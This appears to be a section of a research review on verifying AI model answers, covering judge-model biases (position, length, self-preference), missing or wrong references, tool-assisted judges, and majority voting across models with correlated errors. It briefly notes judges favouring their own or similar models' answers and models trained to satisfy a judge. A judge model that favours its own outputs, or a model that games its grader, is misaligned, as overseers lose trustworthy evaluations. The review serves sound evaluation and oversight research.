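Many published figures for judge models measure how often a judge prefers the same answer as people do. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, Norman and colleagues found that all 21 judges agreed with human experts between 79% and 85% of the time. The gap between the best and worst judge was about 6 points, compared with 32 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench after the researchers corrected for chance agreement.

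One reason is that people comparing two answers consider clarity, helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy. A well-written answer with one false sentence may deserve to win that comparison, but a verifier should still reject it. People also disagree about which answer is better, so no judge can agree with all of them.

Asking people only about correctness doesn't remove the problem, because they can still make mistakes, and a judge model that copied them perfectly would copy those mistakes too. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) inserted factual errors into one of each pair of long answers and asked three people to choose the better one. Excluding ties, they chose the accurate answer 76.8% of the time on average. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026), people researched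 GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models struggle to grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves when they have no reference answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models, mostly to new questions on business and finance, and had three analysts label each one. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference answer, with one the judge had written itself, or with one written by a person.

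They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With no reference, GPT-4o scored 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on those it had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 and 0.21. With a human reference, GPT-4o scored 0.67 and Llama 0.72 on the questions they had got wrong, so the low scores came from the judges lacking the answer rather than from those questions being harder for anyone to mark.

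A judge can't reliably make up for a missing reference answer by writing its own. In pairwise judging with self-written references, GPT-4o's agreement with people (measured by kappa) was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.14 on the rest. A judge can therefore look reliable on average but fail on the questions where its user most needs help. In single-answer judging, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with references it wrote itself.

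A judge can be less accurate with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.46 when judging used no references and 0.21 when it used deliberately wrong ones. They also found that 15 of the 40 model-written references for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. Judges don't always follow the reference. Lee (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges' scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw one judge notice a wrong reference and mark the answer correctly, but most verdicts that went against a wrong reference were errors.

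A judge model needs to see a document to check a claim about it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources didn't include this. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the researchers also showed it the sources, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

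On a larger set of such claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 56.5–58.7% without the source and 77.5–79.5% with it. Adding the source therefore raised discrimination from at most 17 points to at least 55. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using it didn't make up for the missing source. The most relevant 11% of the source text was nearly as useful as all of it. The solar-cell passages helped Opus so little because they were about the right subject but didn't contain the answer.

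Even a correct reference can do harm when there are many good answers. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct summary to a news article that a judge was using to check other summaries, it removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article had brought. (Precision here is the share of the judge's complaints that point to real errors.)

### Order, length and authorship

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its choices departed from an even split between positions. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested four families of open models and found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The figure was 42%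 for Qwen models and 79% for Gemma models.

The effect of answer order on a judge's verdicts can vary greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench's chat answers. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries where the order affected Haiku's verdict, and Haiku chose the second summary in 794 of them. A common remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the bias but leaves many pairs undecided.

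Single-answer judging also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had judges score answers using a rubric, and compared a fixed order for the rubric with a balanced mix of orders. Even with the least biased judge, switching between the two changed the top-ranked answer for 21–38% of prompts.

Judges now seem to have only a small bias towards long answers, though they were once known for favouring them. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since the longer answer is sometimes better.

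Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when it is the best one. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge voted for its own answer even though it was wrong or worse. Roytburg and colleagues pointed out that this still doesn't prove self-preference, because a judge that got the question wrong may be guessing. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, self-preference isn't the cause.

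On average, this comparison explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On one set of general requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, but 4.9 points of that remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so the bias can still be large. The models tested were mostly older and smaller.

Newer judge models also favor their own answers, at least in medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The size of the bias depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors but gave them lower scores than the other judges did.

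A judge may also favour models from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, this measured preference roughly tripled when the researchers counted only pairs of answers where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, because position bias had been masking part of the preference.

### Judges with web search and code

A judge that often fails for lack of information should do better if it can look things up. Findeis and colleagues gave three tools to judges built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The first tool split an answer into separate facts and searched the web for each. The second ran code and could write tests for it, and the third used code to check arithmetic. A model first decided which tools were relevant, and a final model call compared the two answers using the results.

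The tools helped most with difficult programming problems. Without them, the judges chose the correct program in 26–42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs, so self-preference may be part of the reason, although the correct programs also differed in style. Running the code raised one GPT-4o judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%, and a GPT-3.5 judge's from 31% to 71%.

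On the long factual answers, search raised the score of a GPT-4o judge with a very simple prompt from 63% to 81%, above the human figure of 76.8%. But when a longer prompt told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, the judge reached 78% without tools and only 80% with search.

The tools didn't reliably help with mathematics. On 116 word problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools were right about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o judging with the longer prompt and no tools was right more often. On another set of mathematics problems, the judges with tools were more accurate than GPT-4o with that prompt. On easy programming tasks, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points.

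The researchers examined 30 mistakes on general tasks that the tools weren't designed for. In nine, the system chose the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong both with and without tools. Current models would probably use the tools better, but a model still has to decide what to look up and whether the results support the claim. Only the part of the verdict that comes from running the code is an outside check.

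### Before a new task has labels

A judge tuned on a few labelled examples can do much worse on the rest, though developers often assume it will do as well. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, its scores were identical to theirs 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the engineers' scores.

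The judge matched 12 of 15 directories (80%) and 28 of 54 (52%). If the 12 are among the 28, it matched only 16 of the 39 directories it hadn't been tuned on, or 41%. With so few examples, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%, even without any tuning. Engineers had scored only the first 15 directories, and a language model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so the drop isn't purely a failure to match people.

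Rewriting the rubric four times to fix the judge's known mistakes didn't improve its agreement on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which meant it agreed on five more directories. It still missed serious problems. One service never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while an engineer had given it 1.

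A judge's error rates, when known, can be used to correct its estimate of how many answers are right. The true share is (*q* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*), where *q* is the share of answers the judge accepts, and *T* and *F* are its true-positive and false-positive rates. In the solar-cell study, Opus accepted 23.0% of answers when it had nothing else to read. With its measured rates of 69.3% and 11.1%, the formula gives 20.4%, which matches the true share exactly.

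Correcting with the same rates gives a badly wrong result for one of the six systems, which queried the database directly. Opus accepted 66.4% of that system's answers. The formula implies that 95% of all its answers were right, but the true figure was 52.6%. Opus had accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers, four times its average rate, even though the questions were the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that lets a judge's error rates differ between groups of answers, but it still requires rough estimates of those rates.

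Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal its errors. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet had the two largest position biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human ratings. Asking other judges doesn't replace labels either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges make the same errors far more often than chance would predict.

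Having a judge compare the same two answers in both orders gives a minimum error rate without any labels. If one answer is really better and the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. The Gemma judges changed their choice on 79% of pairs, so if every pair had a better answer, at least 39% of their verdicts were wrong. The test can't give a maximum error rate, because a judge that always chooses the worse answer never changes its choice.

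Setting an upper limit on how often a judge accepts wrong answers requires labelled examples, though a modest number can be enough. If people identify 100 wrong answers from the new task and the judge rejects them all, its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. This limit applies only to wrong answers of the same kind, and not to those from a model that has since been trained to satisfy the judge.

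## When is agreement between models evidence that they are right?

Checking whether models agree requires no reference answer or judge, so it is still possible on many of the questions where judge models do worst. But agreement looks the same whether the models all found the right answer or all made the same mistake.

### Condorcet's argument

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why a majority can be more reliable than its members. If every voter answers a yes/no question correctly more than half the time, and voters make mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter. Its accuracy approaches 100% as more voters join.

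If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time. With nine such models, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

These figures hold only if the models' mistakes are independent. Error correlation is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 when the models get exactly the same questions wrong. If it is 0.5 for the three models, then when one is wrong, each of the others is wrong 60% of the time instead of 20%.

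Working out what the majority does in that case takes an assumption about where the correlation comes from. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, assumes that questions differ in difficulty. Each question has its own probability *p* that a model gets it right, and the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The models answer independently once *p* is fixed, but they tend to succeed together on easy questions and fail together on hard ones. For the three models this gives:

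| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 81.6% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| All three agree on the wrong answer | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 98.5% | 88.4% |

The correlated models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and the majority is barely more accurate than one model. If a verifier accepts one model's answer only when the other two give the same one, correlation raises its false-positive rate from 4% to 44% and lowers its discrimination from 60 points to 40. Adding more models wouldn't solve the problem, because under these assumptions a model is more likely to be wrong than right on about 17% of the questions. Even with an unlimited number of models, the majority would be right only about 83% of the time.

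### When wrong answers scatter

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong always agree. Most questions have more possible wrong answers. If three models miscalculate a sum in different places, they will probably get three different results, which shows that something is wrong.

Liu's formula for the shared-error floor takes this into account. The floor is the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. No method that looks only at agreement can detect these errors, because the panel is unanimous. The formula is:

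floor = *s*^*M* × *q*(0) × *q*(1) × … × *q*(*M* − 1), where *q*(*j*) = ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) and *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

Here *M* is the number of models, *a* is their average accuracy and *ρ* is their error correlation. Each *q*(*j*) is the chance that the next model is wrong when the previous *j* models were all wrong, and *s* is the chance that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong.

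For the three models, *k* is 1, and the successive chances of error are 20%, 60% and 73%. Their product, 8.8%, is the chance that all three are wrong. On a yes/no question *s* is 1, so the floor is also 8.8%. If only half of wrong answers are the popular one, all three models are wrong just as often, but they seldom agree when they are. In that case *s*³ is one eighth, and the floor falls to 1.1%.

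Liu tested cross-model agreement on seven benchmarks. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared three ways of choosing one. Self-consistency chose the model's most common answer. In self-scoring, a model rated each solution from 0 to 10. For cross-model agreement, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the system chose the solution whose answer matched the largest number of their answers. The "best possible" column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the 12 solutions was right.

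| Benchmark | Self-scoring | Self-consistency | Cross-model agreement | Best possible | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 93.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
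| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 43.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

Cross-model agreement did best on every benchmark, and self-scoring was never more than 0.1 points ahead of self-consistency. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 20-point advantage on AIME 2024 is a difference of six problems. The advantage over self-consistency on GPQA could be chance.

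Part of the improvement may also come from adding stronger models, whether or not they make different mistakes. When the panel could give its own majority answer instead of choosing among Qwen's solutions, it got 70% of AIME 2024 right. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered this to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Liu therefore compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The clearest evidence that diversity itself helps therefore comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

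Unanimous agreement was much stronger evidence on some benchmarks than on others. The four models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right, and on MMLU-Pro only 70.2%. Agreement was also informative for code, where Liu counted two programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs on a set of inputs. When all the programs agreed, 95.2% passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

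On six GPQA questions, the four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the grading software rejected them because of their wording. In another, all four gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave it per gram. Other cases were real mistakes with a common cause, such as a particle accelerator problem where every model set up the count the same way and got 2,500 revolutions when the answer was 3,536.

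The panel's accuracy of 36.9% on GPQA is also surprisingly low. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 63% of 48 sampled GPQA questions right. Either Liu's version of the questions was harder or the grading rejected many more right answers. If the grading was also too strict on MMLU-Pro, where the panel scored 45.8%, the true floor there is lower than 14.3%.

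The formula's predictions for the floor were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. This accuracy required a version that allows for several popular wrong answers, since the version with only one predicted a floor of 41.1% on MMLU-Pro. The inputs also have to come from questions with known answers, and Liu suggests using a few hundred. A panel can choose an answer without such questions, but its users need them to tell how far to trust it.

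### Agreement with itself

In Liu's tests, the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Because repeated samples tend to share errors, extra samples soon stop helping. On AIME 2024, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43.3% of the time, while four different models achieved 70% with one answer each.

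Ding analysed 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, mostly to GPQA and AIME questions. More consistent answers were more likely to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA tests, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was more consistent than the mid-sized model but no more accurate.

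Step-by-step reasoning can also make wrong answers more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could make a difference, so the overall harm was smaller than the increase in matching errors alone would suggest.

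### When models share a misconception

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that voting across more samples or more models did not consistently improve accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. They gave five open models 100 yes/no questions on each of three subjects (facts, common sense and future events) and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers counted the votes within each model and across all five.

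On the factual questions, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%, but three of the other four gained nothing. On future events, every model stayed close to 50% with or without voting. On Humanity's Last Exam, all five did worse than chance. The exam's creators had filtered out questions that leading models could answer. Models that get a yes/no question wrong also necessarily give the same answer, so shared mistakes were almost inevitable on this set.

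The common-sense results are harder to believe. A single answer from GPT-OSS-120B was right 65.0% of the time, but its majority answer was right only 41.2% of the time. If both figures are correct, then on the questions where the majority was wrong, at least 40% of its answers were right on average. But the models don't seem to have been that undecided, since making the sampling more random changed the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases. The other three sets still support the paper's main conclusion.

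Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favourable case for voting. Liu's formula implies that they are the least favourable, because models that are wrong must all give the same answer (*s* is 1). An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree. But models that learned the same misconception from the same sources will keep giving the same wrong answer. Voting can therefore work well on AIME and fail on yes/no questions about facts, even if the models' errors are equally correlated in both.

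Wrong answers to mathematics problems sometimes cluster, though. When a model's most common answer to a problem in MATH was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong responses, compared with 20–63% on AIME. When several models got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The shared-error floor on MATH-500 is therefore low largely because models seldom get the problems wrong; Liu's panel was right on 95.6% of them.

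A panel of judge models has the same difficulty as a panel answering yes/no questions, because each judge chooses between only a few verdicts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors.

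Some of the judges' errors are debatable, because the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, and the test deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about. Even so, the result suggests having each model solve the problem itself where possible, because when models only approve or reject somebody else's solution, all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Liu's study didn't directly compare panels that solve problems with panels that judge solutions.

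### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

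These shared errors distort the results when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. Kim and colleagues found that this makes weaker models look more accurate than they are, because a wrong answer counts as right if the key contains the same mistake. It also makes stronger models look less accurate than they are, because their right answers count as wrong wherever the key is wrong.

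Models sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. Agreement on multiple-choice tests can therefore come from a shared tendency to favour certain letters.

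When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 current models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

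Whether voting helps depends on the alternative, although the paper concludes that it doesn't help. The 15 models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone who didn't know which model to pick would gain about 10 percentage points on average by using the vote, but Gemini alone would be better for someone who already knew it was the best model for Colombian law.

The share of questions that at least one model got right is almost no evidence of how much knowledge a better voting method could recover. Manrique and colleagues also report this share, 98.4%, and take it to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

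Errors in the test can also make models look more alike than they are. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Several of the hardest questions about Colombian law referred to documents that the models hadn't been given, and one had a contradictory option. Such errors matter most for strong models, which make few real mistakes. If a model appears to be wrong on 8% of questions and 3% of the answer key is wrong, more than a third of its apparent mistakes could come from the key, and other strong models would share them.

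### What predicts shared mistakes

Models from the same company tend to make more of the same mistakes, but higher accuracy in both models can increase this overlap more. On the smaller of two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on wrong answers about 2 points more often than similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5.0.

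Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed common origin. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Accurate models often agree just because they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the measure (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*), where expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of the probability a model gives each option.

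Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and an early comparison suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to avoid it. The study also found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

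By contrast, the Colombian law study can't show whether ability or developer matters more for shared errors, because the researchers counted all matching answers, including the right ones. By that measure, the models grouped by ability rather than by developer.

Much newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across six leading models, the error correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using models from different companies made no real difference.

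It isn't clear why stronger models share more errors. They may learn from increasingly similar data, or the questions they still get wrong may mislead them all in the same way. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, training on preferences between answers, which is a common step in making a chatbot. When they trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

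### Does choosing different models help?

Researchers often express the value of a panel as an effective number of votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is their average error correlation. For Kohli's nine judges, *φ* was 0.391, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

Mixing strong and weak models raises the effective number of votes, but the majority may still be less accurate than that of a smaller group. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the others. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they added many errors as well as independence.

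Part of that independence comes from the difference in the models' error rates. If one model is wrong 11% of the time and another 34%, their error correlation can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker model makes every mistake the stronger one makes. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less far ahead, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority, at 71.3%, but that was only about the same as the average accuracy of GPT, Claude and Grok individually.

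It may be better to look for models of similar ability that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to look for them without labelled answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately. The more patterns the responses share, the more space it saves. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so the measure mainly reflected the order of the characters.

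Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where zero is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the least diverse group of pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse, so even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The relationship between diversity and shared failure remained after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared failure, which was almost the same in the most and least similar groups. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether panels chosen for diversity give better answers. The models also weren't rewarded for matching each other, as they would be if developers used agreement as a reward in training.

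Counting votes differently has mostly failed to make up for the errors models share. Kohli tested established methods, including giving more weight to more accurate judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. In Althoubi's tests of self-consistency, none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain majority vote. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), however, combining models with weights learned from past prediction-market questions gave better forecasts than any single model.

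Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried a method designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how others will vote, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. Harrisburg then gets more votes than the group predicted and wins. The method brought no consistent gain with language models, because a group of models rarely included a minority that knew the answer and expected the others to get it wrong.

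Disagreement between models can still show where more work is needed. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the same paper, suggests using voting patterns to decide which questions to check with evidence, tools or a person. Liu tested a version of the four-model panel that called the last two models only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500 it matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. But if the first two models make the same mistake, the system accepts their answer without calling the others.

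## How do the three sources compare on the same questions?

Error rates measured on different sets of questions can't show which verifier is better. A fair comparison requires running both verifiers on the same questions and scoring them against an outside check. Few studies do this, and even fewer include all three sources.

### Settling prediction markets

Kota used 1,189 yes/no questions from KalshiBench, with Kalshi's settlements as ground truth. All the markets had closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen the outcomes in training. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Three models read the same sources, and each gave an answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons. Each model alone acts as a judge with retrieved evidence, so the study compares a single judge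 with agreement among all three.

Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third is uncertain because it appears as GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis and as GPT-4o in the results tables.

On their own, the three models were right 81.2% to 82.4% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident answers was right 83.4% of the time.

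The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek, the best single model. Kota calls the improvement significant but reports no significance test. The thesis's figures for how often the models were wrong together imply that DeepSeek and the plain majority disagreed on only 44 questions, with the majority right on 25 and DeepSeek on 19. Weighting by confidence then changed eight of the majority's answers, seven of them for the better. With so few disagreements, a lead of 12 questions could be due to chance.

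If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The majority was wrong on 203 questions, and on 114 of these all three models gave the same wrong answer.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the shared sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 before 2026. The sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models inferred from the lack of later reports that it hadn't. Models that each ran their own search might have made different mistakes, but Kota didn't test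 this. The models also had no option to answer that the sources were inconclusive.

Accuracy varied much more between topics than between methods. The weighted vote was right on 93% of questions about sports and financial markets, 91% about elections, 79% about politics, 66% about cryptocurrency and 58% about companies. On politics, the vote got ten more of the 311 questions right than the best single model. On elections, the best single model got three more of the 80 questions right than the vote, because the other two models sometimes outvoted it when it was right.

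### Does it help if the models discuss the question?

In a second run, each of Kota's models answered alone, read the other two models' answers and reasons, and answered again. The majority answer after this discussion was right only 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers after reading confident but wrong ones.

The thesis's own counts don't support this, because almost the entire drop happened before any discussion. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 individual answers during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The final scores therefore imply that each model was right only 75–76% of the time before it saw the others' answers. Even when all three models agreed at the start of this run, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the earlier run.

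Something else must have differed between the runs, possibly the opening prompt. In the discussion run, it told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and described the sources as reputable, while the earlier prompt did neither. This may have made the models more likely to answer "no" when the sources didn't cover the point, but nobody has tested this. The discussion was also restrained because the prompt told models to change an answer only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning.

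In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment that separated the effect of discussion from that of thinking for longer. They gave a question to three copies of the same small model. In one version, the copies read each other's answers and revised their own for three rounds. In the other, each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Compared with a vote on the first answers, discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for two of the three models tested and by 0.5 points, which could be chance, for the third.

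Discussion had a larger effect on the value of the copies' agreement as evidence. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after reconsidering alone. On questions where the three copies had disagreed at first, their answers after twelve rounds of discussion were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone. When a 2–1 split became unanimous, the group usually settled on the majority's original answer.

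The written reasons may not be what changes a model's answer, either. Batra and colleagues stopped models that were about to change their answers and made them answer straight away. In 49–65% of cases, the model already gave the new answer before writing any reasoning of its own. The figure was 13–35% for models that changed their answers while working alone.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, the agents' average accuracy is a martingale, meaning its expected value in the next round equals its current value. Discussion can make a particular group more or less accurate, but on average it corrects as many answers as it spoils. Kota's 43 corrections and 45 new errors fit this well. In the same model, voting does help when the right answer is more popular than any other. If the right answer leads by a margin *Δ* among *K* possible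 answers, the paper's guarantee applies once there are more than *K*/*Δ*² independent voters. With four options and a 20-point lead, that is more than 100 voters, although smaller groups can still benefit.

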